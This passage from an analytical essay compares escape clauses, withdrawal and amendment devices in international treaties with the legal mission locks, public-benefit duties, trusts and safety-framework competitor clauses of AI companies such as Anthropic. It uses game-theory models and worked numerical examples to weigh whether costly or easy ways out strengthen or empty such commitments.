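# Escape clauses in international agreements as a model for mission locks at AI companies

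## Ways out of a treaty and ways out of a corporate mission

Some companies that build advanced AI have promised, in legal documents, to serve a public purpose as well as their shareholders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of them. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares, gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to stop a company's owners or managers from abandoning such a purpose.

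Mission locks have ways out that let some group of people, by a vote or under certain conditions, rewrite the company's purpose or set a safeguard aside. A built-in way out might make the company's commitment more durable, or it might mean that there was no commitment. Scholars of international relations have long asked the same question about treaties, which vary a good deal in how much flexibility they allow. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, contrast the rigid promises of the Outer Space Treaty with those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can alter their obligations in unusual circumstances. If treaty scholars know when a way out helps, people who draft company charters might be able to use their findings.

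Nobody who makes a long-term promise can foresee the conditions under which they will have to keep it. Circumstances may change so much that keeping it does no one any good, or they may hardly change while breaking it becomes very attractive to the party that made it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, list events that can change the pressure on a government that has promised low tariffs, including a price shift that increases foreign competition and a shift in public opinion towards protection. The leaders who sign cannot know how strong that pressure will be in later years, at home or abroad. The founders of an AI company likewise promise caution before they know what their rivals will do or how dangerous their own models will become.

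Pressure to depart from an agreement remains even when the agreement bans every departure. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer describes the trade-off in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. If a way out is too easy to use, parties use it whenever the rules become inconvenient, and partners who expect this put less effort into complying. If it is too hard, states may refuse to join, or they may join and then openly violate the treaty when complying becomes more burdensome. Drafters therefore have to decide how hard a way out should be to use, which depends on what kind it is.

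### Five ways to loosen a treaty

Helfer sorts the devices by the stage of a treaty's life at which they operate, and by whether one state can use them alone.

A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty, declaring that a particular provision will not bind it or will bind it only in a modified form. The rest of the treaty applies as written, and the exception lasts until the state withdraws it. The state decides this alone, though some treaties forbid reservations and others allow them only for certain clauses.

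An escape clause lets a party to a treaty in force suspend an obligation temporarily, under stated conditions, while staying in the agreement. The equivalent in human-rights treaties is a derogation, a declared and temporary suspension of some rights during an emergency. A party can invoke an escape clause without the others' consent, so it matters who judges whether the conditions hold. If the invoking party does, the clause is called self-judging. Rosendorff and Milner point out that most trade agreements have escape clauses, while SALT, the Cold War agreements on strategic arms, did not.

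A withdrawal clause lets a state leave a treaty altogether, ending all its obligations under it. The state must usually give six or twelve months' notice, but most clauses don't require a reason. Some arms-control treaties do, but according to Helfer they generally let the departing state decide whether its own reason is good enough. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs how treaties work, a treaty with no withdrawal clause gives no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

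The remaining two devices, amendment routes and fixed durations, are collective. An amendment route is a procedure by which the parties can permanently change the obligation. These procedures vary widely, and Bélanger and Morin, in *Treaty amendment procedures*, developed a typology to classify the 491 they found across 691 environmental agreements. Under a fixed duration, the parties agree at the outset that the whole bargain will lapse on a set date unless they renew it. Koremenos, in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), treats this as a form of insurance, because states that might refuse an open-ended promise can accept a short one. In her random sample of agreements, states chose finite terms more often when the future was more uncertain.

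Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, call escape clauses "adaptive" flexibility, since they deal with one unusual case and leave the institution as it was. They call renegotiation and expiry dates "transformative", since these allow the institution itself to change. Thompson, in *Rational Design in Motion*, matches each kind of flexibility to a kind of uncertainty. Adaptive flexibility suits cases where one member may run into trouble of its own and need to depart from the rules for a while, and transformative flexibility suits cases where all the members may learn that the rules rest on a mistake. An AI company could face either situation, and a clause that suits one could be quite wrong for the other. A rival's reckless release would be an example of the first, and a discovery that the company's own safeguards do not work would be closer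 to the second.

### A sample escape clause: GATT Article XIX

In the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governments gave each other tariff concessions, which were promises not to charge more than a stated duty on a given product. Article XIX let them suspend those promises, and they did so 150 times between 1950 and 1994. The article's substance came from a 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a chapter of its guide to the GATT, contains the text and its early interpretation.

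A government can invoke the escape clause only if imports of the product have increased as a result of both "unforeseen developments" and its obligations under the agreement. The imports must also cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers of similar or competing goods.

Czechoslovakia complained when the United States used Article XIX to withdraw a concession on women's fur felt hats. In 1951 a working party found that a change in hat fashions was not in itself an unforeseen development, but that American negotiators could not have been expected to foresee how much this change would affect competition. It found the data on injury inconclusive and gave the United States the benefit of the doubt, so the complaint failed. Article XIX was therefore not self-judging, since other governments could review a claim, but the reviewers gave the invoking government a lot of leeway.

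The original text allowed suspension only "for such time as may be necessary" to prevent or remedy the injury. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which took effect when the WTO replaced the GATT organisation in 1995, set fixed limits. A safeguard may now last up to four years, or up to eight if the government shows that it is still needed and that the industry is adjusting. If a government expects the measure to last more than a year, it must relax it in steps. Once the measure ends, the government generally cannot use another on the same product for two years or for as long as the first one lasted, whichever is longer, although the rule is looser for very short measures.

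Article XIX also requires a government to give written notice and offer to consult the exporting countries that stand to lose, before it acts if possible. If they reach no agreement, the government may go ahead, but the exporters may then suspend "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own. Roughly, if a new hat tariff costs an exporter ten million dollars of trade, that country may put up barriers against about ten million dollars' worth of the other side's goods. To avoid this, the government invoking the clause can offer compensation, usually by lowering some other tariff. The escape cost of a clause is whatever a party must give up, prove or suffer to use it.

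The 1995 agreement requires a public investigation and a published report before a government acts, so the government has more to prove than it did under the old text. But the agreement also bars retaliation for the first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules. A government with a sound case therefore faces a smaller penalty than before, at least for a while.

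### The corporate devices

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that sets its purpose, share classes and voting rules. A share normally combines a claim on profits with a vote, but a charter can create share classes that separate the two. For example, Anthropic's Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, carry the same claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one.

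Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in the charter. The duty is fairly loose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to members of the public as beneficiaries of the purpose. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic closed its public offering on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and at that price about 24,100 shares would be enough.

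Some founders want someone with no financial stake to protect their company's purpose. An ordinary trust holds property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them, while a purpose trust holds it to serve a goal. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain how they helped design a purpose trust as Anthropic's outside counsel. Its trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, now a majority of the board.

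A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. The commitments in it are usually conditional. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions before going further. The framework is not part of the charter, and the company can generally revise it without asking shareholders. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax safeguards if a rival proceeds without them.

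The table pairs these devices with their nearest relatives among treaties. None of the matches is exact.

| Corporate device | Nearest treaty device | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to change the charter's purpose or voting rules | Amendment route | The public that the purpose is meant to serve has no vote |
| Vote to remove the public purpose altogether | Withdrawal clause | In law this is just another charter amendment |
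| Share class that expires on a set date | Fixed duration | The special votes lapse, but the stated purpose remains |
| Directors' duty to balance profit and purpose | A vague term that each party interprets for itself | A court can review the balance, though only at a shareholder's request |
| Competitor clause in a safety framework | Escape clause | The company usually judges the trigger and can rewrite the clause |

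Reservations are missing because a company that writes its own charter can leave out whatever it does not want to promise.

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states has joined, and less formal promises can have similar conditions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reads the October version of Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company is willing to accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will carry out the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole industry does. On that reading, the company's obligation to carry out those remaining measures has not yet begun, so the company has not escaped from it.

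Many of the ways out of a corporate mission are amendment procedures. Delaware's general rule is that the board proposes a charter amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, though a charter can require more. The same rule applies when a public benefit corporation drops its public purpose, because the state's provisions on these corporations add no special vote for that. Morley and colleagues write of building "mechanisms for flexibility" into the trust. The ones they describe, as they stood in 2023, are all procedures for amendment by some combination of trustees, directors and shareholders, and none lets a rule lapse for two years and then return.

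At AI companies, escape clauses appear mainly in the safety frameworks. Like Article XIX, a competitor clause lets the party that made a promise do less than it promised when an outside event puts it under pressure, while officially remaining committed. Whether the clause also has a time limit, a notice requirement or any real escape cost depends on how each company has drafted it. The United States could not rewrite Article XIX when it wanted relief for its hatmakers, so it had to argue that it met the conditions. A company that finds the conditions of its own escape clause awkward can usually amend the framework, and drafting inside the framework cannot easily fix this.

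## The view that a costly way out makes a commitment last

Defenders of escape clauses expect a government under enough pressure at home to raise a tariff whether or not the treaty allows it. If the treaty doesn't allow it, the other members see a broken promise and may stop keeping their own. An escape clause lets the government raise the tariff lawfully, accept a penalty that all members agreed on beforehand, and then return to its obligations.

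The cost of using an escape clause discourages governments from using it casually. A government that accepts the cost also shows its partners that it still values the agreement, since a government that had given up on it would have no reason to accept the cost. Defenders of this view conclude that a commitment with the right escape cost can outlast one that allows no exceptions, and that parties will sign more readily if they know they have a way out.

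### The Rosendorff and Milner model

Rosendorff and Milner put this argument into a mathematical model based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. The parties are two trading governments, and cheating means raising a tariff. Each government would most like to protect its own industry while the other keeps its market open. Its second choice is for both to stay open, its third is for both to protect, and its last is to stay open while the other protects.

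If the governments met only once, both would protect. But they meet every period, so each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. In the harshest version, called a grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation for good. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period compared with this one. At a discount factor of 0.8, a benefit of 10 next period is worth 8 now.

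Write δ for the discount factor, B for the largest gain a government could ever get from cheating once, and G for the average amount per period by which mutual cooperation beats mutual protection. The threat keeps both governments honest at all times if

δ > B / (G + B).

A large B is a problem for the treaty even if it is rare, because the threat has to deter cheating when B is at its highest.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of domestic firms, and the weight it puts on profits changes unpredictably from period to period. When those firms are politically strong, the government has a lot to gain from cheating. Each government knows how much pressure it is under now, but not how much the other is under. Eventually one of them may face pressure so strong that it cheats on a treaty it would have liked to keep. The political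 scientist Robert Putnam called this "involuntary defection".

The escape clause gives each government a third option besides complying and cheating. A government can raise its tariff for one period at a cost, k, and its partner does not retaliate. The governments agree on k before play begins, when neither knows which of them will need the clause first.

In each period a government then compares its temptation with k. It complies if the temptation is smaller and would rather pay and escape if it is larger. The most it will pay is K, the cost at which it would be just as happy to cheat openly and lose the treaty forever. If k is above K, nobody uses the clause, and a government under severe pressure breaks the treaty, which is bound to happen eventually unless governments are very patient. If k is very low, no government leaves the treaty, but governments escape so often that it hardly lowers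 tariffs. Two identical governments will therefore choose the k that makes the arrangement most valuable to them, or K if that is lower.

A government pays because it wants the other governments to keep cooperating, so no court or police force has to collect the payment. The international institution only needs to confirm that the government has paid.

Rosendorff and Milner find both kinds of mistake in the history of exchange rates. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed rates after the Second World War, a country could devalue if it faced a "fundamental disequilibrium". Economists could not agree on what that meant, and countries often invoked it. In Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, governments made realignment harder as they moved towards a single currency, and Britain and Italy left in 1992. The cases fit the model but don't test it, because much else was happening in both.

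The model also addresses whether parties sign at all. James Fearon, another political scientist, had pointed out that governments bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. An escape clause makes those terms less final. The legal scholar Alan Sykes had similarly argued that politicians concede more on tariffs when they know that the concessions are "escapable". A related idea in contract law, the theory of efficient breach, holds that the law should let a party break a contract and pay damages when performing it would cost more than it is worth.

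Rosendorff and Milner prove that an agreement with an escape clause can survive however heavily governments discount the future, as long as the cost of using the clause is low enough. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they count periods when a government pays to use the clause as cooperation, while conceding that there is no "true" cooperation in them. Two very short-sighted governments could belong to a durable treaty and ignore its rules most of the time. The model's more useful result is that, at the right cost, the clause leaves both governments at least as well off, by their own reckoning, as they would be without it.

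### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose two parties each get 3 per period if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In each period, each party independently has a 10% chance of coming under pressure that only it can see. This pressure adds 10 to whatever that party gets from defecting. The discount factor is 0.8, and a defection without payment ends cooperation for good.

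Without a treaty, both sides always defect. Each gets 1 per period, plus another 10 in one period out of ten, for an average of 2 per period. That is worth 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 in total.

Under a rigid treaty, a party under pressure gains 12 by defecting on a partner that complies, because it gets 15 instead of 3. It then loses future cooperation, which is worth at most 1 per period, since each party would get 3 per period if both always complied and 2 without a treaty. Losing 1 per period from the next period onwards is equivalent to losing only 4 today, so the party defects. By the formula above, the discount factor would have to exceed 12/13, or about 0.92, to prevent this.

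The rigid treaty therefore collapses the first time either party comes under pressure. The chance of that is 19% in each period, so on average the collapse comes after a little over five periods. To find the treaty's value V to each party, take the four things that can happen in a period. With probability 0.81 neither party is under pressure, each gets 3, and the treaty continues. Otherwise a party gets 15 if it alone is under pressure, 0 if only its partner is, and 11 if both are, and from then on it has the no-treaty value of 10, which is worth 8 today:

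V = 0.81 × (3 + 0.8V) + 0.09 × (15 + 8) + 0.09 × (0 + 8) + 0.01 × (11 + 8)

This gives V = 5.41 / 0.352, or about 15.4.

We next add an escape clause that lets a party defect if it pays its partner a fee. We assume for now that parties escape only under pressure. The average payoff per period is then 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 15 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 11 = 3.89. The fee drops out because each party expects to receive it as often as it pays it. The treaty never ends, so it is worth 3.89 / 0.2 = 19.45 to each party.

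The fee, f, has to be high enough that a party under no pressure doesn't pretend to be under pressure. Such a party doesn't know whether its partner is about to escape. It can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × f if it complies, and 0.9 × (5 − f) + 0.1 × 1 if it escapes without need. The last term doesn't include f because the two fees cancel if both parties escape. Complying is better if f is more than 1.9.

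The fee must also be low enough that a party under pressure will pay it rather than defect. Defecting would save the fee, but from the next period the party would have the no-treaty value of 10 instead of the treaty value of 19.45. That loss of 9.45 is equivalent to 7.56 today, so the party will pay a fee of up to 7.56.

Suppose the drafters set the fee at 1. A party under no pressure gains 2 by escaping if its partner complies and 1 if its partner escapes too, so the fee does not deter it in either case. Both parties escape in every period, and the treaty is worth 10, the same as no treaty. Neither party has a reason to pay the fee, because it would lose nothing if the treaty ended.

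At a fee of 9, it is cheaper for a party under pressure to break the treaty than to pay, so it doesn't use the clause. The treaty then collapses at the first shock, as the rigid one does.

| Arrangement | What the parties do | Value to each party | Value leaving out the extra 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | Defect in every period | 10 | 5 |
| Fee of 1 | Defect in every period | 10 | 5 |
| Rigid treaty | Comply until the first shock, then defect forever | 15.4 | 10.4 |
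| Fee of 9 | Comply until the first shock, then defect forever | 15.4 | 10.4 |
| Fee between 1.9 and 7.56 | Defect and pay under pressure, otherwise comply | 19.45 | 14.45 |

The last column is included because the example may seem to favour escape by counting relief from pressure as a real benefit. A treaty that both parties always obeyed would be worth only 15 to each, less than the treaty with escapes. When one party is under pressure, their combined payoff is 15 if it defects and 6 if it complies, so by their own accounting it should defect. A fee of 3 would then leave the partner as well off as if nothing had happened.

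An outsider might see no value in that relief. The public gains nothing, for instance, when a company eases the pressure on itself by dropping a safeguard. Leaving out the extra 10 doesn't change how the parties behave, but it lowers the value of the treaty with escapes to 14.45, slightly below the 15 for perfect compliance. But perfect compliance was never available at this discount factor, and the rigid treaty that was available is worth only 10.4. The clause is therefore still worth having, but only as the best option that parties under pressure will stick to.

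In Rosendorff and Milner's model, unlike in this example, the party that escapes loses k but its partner does not receive it. If the fee is wasted in this way, the workable range shrinks to between 1.9 and 5.4, and the treaty's value falls from 18.5 at the bottom of that range to 16.75 at the top. The treaty is still worth more than a rigid one, but the parties do better if the fee goes to whoever the escape has hurt.

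When the fee is high, above about 3.9, a party will pay only if it trusts its partner to pay in turn. If each expects the other to cheat at the next shock, each also expects the treaty to end sooner. That makes the treaty less worth protecting, so cheating becomes the sensible choice for both.

### Pressure that nobody else can see

The fee has a lower limit because only each party knows how much pressure it is under. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, examined agreements between governments that cannot check each other's claims and have no outside authority to make them comply. Such an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government keeps its promise only as long as it prefers to.

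WTO members mostly promise tariff ceilings and may charge any tariff below them. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, an escape clause is a second, higher ceiling for exceptional times. If governments give up nothing by using the clause, any government that wants a tariff above the lower ceiling will say that times are exceptional, and nobody can prove otherwise. The lower ceiling then has no effect. Bagwell and Staiger prove that such a clause can never improve on a single, well-chosen ceiling.

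They then consider three ways to make escape costly. The first requires a government that escapes to charge exactly the higher tariff, which is unattractive if it is under only mild pressure and would have preferred a tariff in between. The second requires it to pay its trading partner. The third prevents a government that escapes in one period from escaping again in the next. They offer this as the first formal justification for the WTO rule that stops a government from quickly imposing a second safeguard on the same product.

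Payment gives the best result. Two sufficiently patient governments can reach the tariffs that are best for them jointly if the payment rises with the tariff a government claims to need. The payment has to rise steeply enough to deter governments from overstating that need, and a government must still prefer paying to wrecking the agreement. The same two limits produced 1.9 and 7.56 in the example. Bagwell and Staiger were therefore uneasy about the WTO's decision to suspend the right of retaliation for the first three years of some safeguards, though they thought the waiting rule might partly serve the same purpose.

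Their negative result depends on the pressure being impossible to verify. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) assumes instead that a government can prove its need through a costly investigation. The government may set any tariff below its ceiling, but must go through the investigation to exceed it. The expense of the investigation serves as the escape cost, although nobody receives compensation. In the model, governments agree on lower ceilings when proof costs less, so parties can promise more where claims are easy to check.

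Beshkar and Bond also describe a less visible kind of flexibility. In 2007, governments charged tariffs below their promised ceilings on about 54% of the product lines the two examined across 106 WTO members. Those governments could raise tariffs without invoking any clause, because they had promised less than they were already doing. An AI company could leave itself similar room by promising only safeguards that fall well short of its current practice. Removing an escape clause might therefore lead drafters to weaken the promise.

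### When drafters should want flexibility

Tariff models explain one kind of clause. Koremenos and colleagues offered three conjectures about when states will build flexibility into agreements more generally. Flexibility should increase with uncertainty about the state of the world, because a state that can adjust later risks less by joining now. It should also increase when states disagree more about how to divide the gains, since a division they can revisit is less worth fighting over. And it should decrease as the number of parties grows, because every adjustment involves more parties and gives more of them a chance to hold out for a better deal.

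The conjecture about uncertainty did best in the case studies they commissioned, with support from all five that addressed it. Three of four supported the conjecture about dividing the gains, and the only one that addressed the conjecture about the number of parties supported it. The contributors chose which conjectures to address, so this is mild evidence, and statistical tests on larger samples are more informative. But the studies do show how the mechanism can work. In postwar European payments, airline fares and trade, members could adjust to economic surprises without dismantling the institution.

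The editors acknowledge two limits to their account. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, who contributed the study of environmental agreements, observed that rigidity also has benefits. If one state pays another to stop polluting a river, each side's gain depends on the other doing exactly what it promised, so neither wants the other to have a way out. The editors also accepted Alexander Wendt's objection that the whole project treats uncertainty as risk, assuming that the parties know what could happen and how likely each event is.

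Wendt's objection matters a good deal for AI companies. The parties in the worked example could calculate a sensible fee because they knew that pressure would come one period in ten and be worth 10. The founders of an AI company have no such figures and may not even be able to list the events that would strain their promise, so they could easily set the escape cost too low or too high without knowing it. They may also have designed the lock itself badly, which a temporary suspension would not fix.

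### The companies' own case for revisable locks

Anthropic mainly cited the possibility of bad design when it explained its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It wanted the trust because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary corporation, while advanced AI could harm people who have no contract with the company and no say in it.

Anthropic described the trust as an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. It saw a conflict between making the trust hard to get around when the stakes were high and leaving room to correct it, since it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". Most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

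The supermajority was to grow as the trustees gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic reasoned that by then it would have more experience and less need to revise the design, while the stakes would be higher. This fits the conjecture that flexibility should increase with uncertainty, which implies that change should be easiest at the beginning if the founders are most uncertain then. The schedule assumes that uncertainty about the trust falls over time, which may not hold if the technology changes faster than the trustees gain experience.

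The company's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, gave a further reason, describing the failsafe as protection for stockholders against the trustees' actions. The trustees choose their successors after consulting the company, and no outside electorate can vote them out. Stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can sue to enforce the trust's terms, but a lawsuit would be of little use against trustees who used their powers unwisely without exceeding them.

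These reasons suggest an argument about adoption that closely resembles Sykes's argument about tariffs. Anthropic held that its safety research required frontier models, which required a great deal of investors' money. If a company asked investors to let five people with no financial stake choose most of its board, permanently and with no means of correction, many would refuse or would accept only a weaker, advisory body. The founders might also hesitate, since they could be wrong about the design or the trustees. If a large majority can correct a serious mistake, both groups can agree to a much stronger lock than they would otherwise accept.

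Anthropic's history shows some sign of such a bargain. When the company created the trust's special shares at the close of a funding round, it also created a board seat that investors in that round and later ones would fill. But neither the company nor its lawyers reported that any investor had made the failsafe a condition of investing. The lock would plausibly have been weaker without the failsafe, but nobody has shown this.

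The failsafe is an amendment route, so changes made through it do not expire as tariff safeguards do. It also lacks the payment that makes escape clauses work in the models. In the worked example, the party that escapes pays the party it harms. Stockholders who vote to weaken the trust pay the public nothing, and their only escape cost is the effort of gathering the votes. That may be enough if the votes belong to many people with different interests, who would agree only when the trust had plainly gone wrong. If a few allies hold the votes, the escape cost could be close to the fee of 1.

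The distribution of votes has changed since 2023. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October, a company owned by the co-founders would hold a share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, outside investors cannot rely on the failsafe to protect them, and how hard it is to use depends on how hard it is for the founders to persuade their staff.

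Making the trust impossible to amend would not necessarily be safer. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a party facing an escape cost above K breaks the agreement instead of using the escape clause. Similarly, if the trust went badly wrong and couldn't be amended, founders and investors could move their people and money to a new company without one.

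## The view that an easy way out empties the commitment

Sceptics doubt that compliance alone shows a treaty has achieved anything. States easily comply with a treaty that requires only what they would have done anyway. An escape clause can let them comply just as easily, without changing what they do, even if the treaty's written promise is ambitious. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, very short-sighted governments stay in their treaty but ignore its rules most of the time, which is the kind of apparent success that sceptics have in mind.

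### What a high rate of compliance shows

By the early 1990s several scholars had reported that states mostly keep their treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes violations. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that most violations come from vague wording, limited capacity or unexpected change, and that consultation and technical help deal with them better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but reject this conclusion about sanctions, because states choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

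Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that kept its funding. She finds few in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse can play Haydn instead of Mahler, so her count means little unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

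The equivalent of difficulty for a treaty is depth, or how far it requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues admit that any estimate of depth is crude, since nobody can observe what the parties would have done otherwise. They suggest comparing the treaty's demands with the parties' conduct at the time of signing, or with the trend before it.

They also explain why deep treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model, two governments would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. As the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. At a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Governments that dislike punishing each other will therefore sign shallow treaties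 and have excellent compliance records.

Downs and colleagues find this pattern in arms control. The first SALT agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The far more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s had the worst compliance problems. The deep cuts at the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they came without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is plausible, but it shows how much their argument depends on guesses about what states would otherwise have done.

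Compliance can rise while conduct stays the same. Suppose ten countries would each emit 100 units of a pollutant without a treaty. They sign one that limits each to 70. Four cut to 70, and the other six only to 90. The drafters could then bring all ten into compliance, with no change in emissions, by excusing any country that judges itself to be in economic difficulty or by raising the limit to 90.

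| Rule | Countries in compliance | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | None needed | 1,000 |
| Limit of 70, no way out | 4 of 10 | 820 |
| Limit of 70, with a hardship clause | 10 of 10 | 820 |
| Limit of 90 | 10 of 10 | 820 at first |

Either change takes compliance from 40% to 100% without removing any pollution. If the limit is 90, the four countries that cut to 70 may see no reason to keep doing more than they have to. If they relax to 90 as well, total emissions rise to 900 and compliance stays at 100%.

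### A trust that nobody has to overrule

Critics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have a similar worry about its failsafe, which lets a supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch" and assume that fear of it will deter the trust's appointed directors from doing anything a supermajority strongly opposes. Fried also told a reporter, speaking of investors' objections, "I expect the guardians will back off" (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

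If that is right, the stockholders' power to overrule the trust works even if they never use it. Outsiders would see no overrides, but they would also see none if the trust were independent and the stockholders happened to agree with it. They can therefore learn little about the trust's independence from the absence of overrides.

When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed how large the supermajority had to be. Some critics took the silence as a bad sign, because a company with a very high threshold would have good reason to publish it.

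Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes the trust's directors more likely to do too little for the mission, but they don't think it makes the trust useless. They doubt that a supermajority would strongly object if humanity were really at risk, and they think fear of public criticism or government intervention might also hold investors back. This is reassuring only if investors recognise the danger. The hard case is when the trustees see a serious risk and the investors see an unreasonable delay, because Fried and Reiter expect investors to use the switch mainly when they think the directors are being unreasonable.

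### Who a cheap exit attracts

Defenders of flexibility expect a way out to bring in more parties, but some of those parties may join only because they won't have to keep the promise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten companies are deciding whether to sign a safety pledge. Four are already careful and would spend 1 to comply, while the other six would spend 8. Customers can't tell which signatories comply, but they know what share do, so a signature is worth 6 times that share. If the pledge has no way out, and customers can see when a company breaks it, only the four careful companies sign. Each signature is then worth 6, so each company gains 5 after the cost of complying.

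Now suppose that a signatory can quietly suspend the pledge at a cost of 2. If all ten sign and the six suspend at once, only 40% comply and a signature is worth 2.4. This is still more than the cost of suspending, so each of the six gains 0.4 by signing. Each careful company now gains 1.4 instead of 5. Membership has grown from four to ten without making any company safer. An escape cost above 4.8 would keep all six out, because a signature would be worth only 4.8 to the first of them to join.

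Downs and colleagues suggest instead admitting only states that will seldom need to defect, so that the members could set and enforce a deeper standard. They think this may explain why many deep agreements have few members, though they say they don't know whether states have to choose between depth and a large membership.

AI companies can profit from looking safe. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, says Anthropic's business relies on trust and predictability, with banks, insurers and drugmakers among its biggest clients. Within months of Anthropic publishing the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, two rivals adopted similar frameworks. They may have found the idea persuasive, or noticed that a policy they could revise themselves would constrain them little.

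This accusation is harder to make about mission locks. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have raised money from investors and given self-appointed guardians of a conflicting mission the power to override the investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Gioino, they also note that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt such a structure when they left OpenAI to found their own companies. If a lock with a kill switch were an easy way to look responsible, more founders would probably have one.

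### Pressure that responds to the rules

Lobbyists can read a treaty and work out how much pressure it takes to trigger its escape clause, but in most models of these clauses the treaty has no effect on political pressure. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* (Buzard 2020) changes the standard tariff model so that, after the governments have signed, an industry decides how hard to lobby. The pressure on a government then comes partly from outside shocks and partly from the industry's own efforts.

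Suppose a clause lets a government raise its tariff whenever pressure reaches 10. A bad year produces 10 on its own. An ordinary year produces 4, and the industry can supply the other 6 by lobbying. Buzard proves that if the two sources of pressure add up, and the industry wants a higher tariff than the clause allows, the normal tariff ceiling never applies. The government's claim to be under a pressure of 10 is true, so even an inspector who could measure pressure perfectly would have to approve it.

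Lobbying is a problem for the idea that the right escape cost will prevent misuse of a clause. In the scheme that Buzard takes from Bagwell and Staiger, a government that escapes compensates its trading partner. But the industry gets all the benefit of the tariff and pays almost none of the compensation, so it lobbies as hard as before and the government keeps using the clause. Making the industry wait before it can be protected again works better, because the wait hurts the industry itself.

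Buzard's main remedy is to tie the clause to economic facts that lobbying can't change, and to allow only as much protection as those facts justify. The WTO's safeguard rules do roughly this by testing for rising imports and serious injury. Buzard suggests this may be why governments seldom use safeguards, since industries can turn to other forms of protection that are easier to manipulate. The argument is theoretical, and Buzard doesn't test it statistically.

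Buzard's point about who pays applies to companies too. If a company were fined for setting aside a safeguard, its shareholders would bear most of the fine, while the managers who wanted the release might get the credit. A competitor clause has a further weakness, because a company that releases models quickly gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which may then trigger the clause.

The amendment route can attract pressure in the same way. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the state attorneys general to modify the agreement it reached with them in October 2025. This was only a forecast, but it shows how people under pressure can try to get the rule itself changed once they know who can change it.

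### When the party that promised is also the judge

Unlike lobbyists, who have to persuade someone else, a party with a self-judging clause can decide for itself whether the clause applies. If nobody can challenge its decision, the promise binds it only as long as it chooses to comply.

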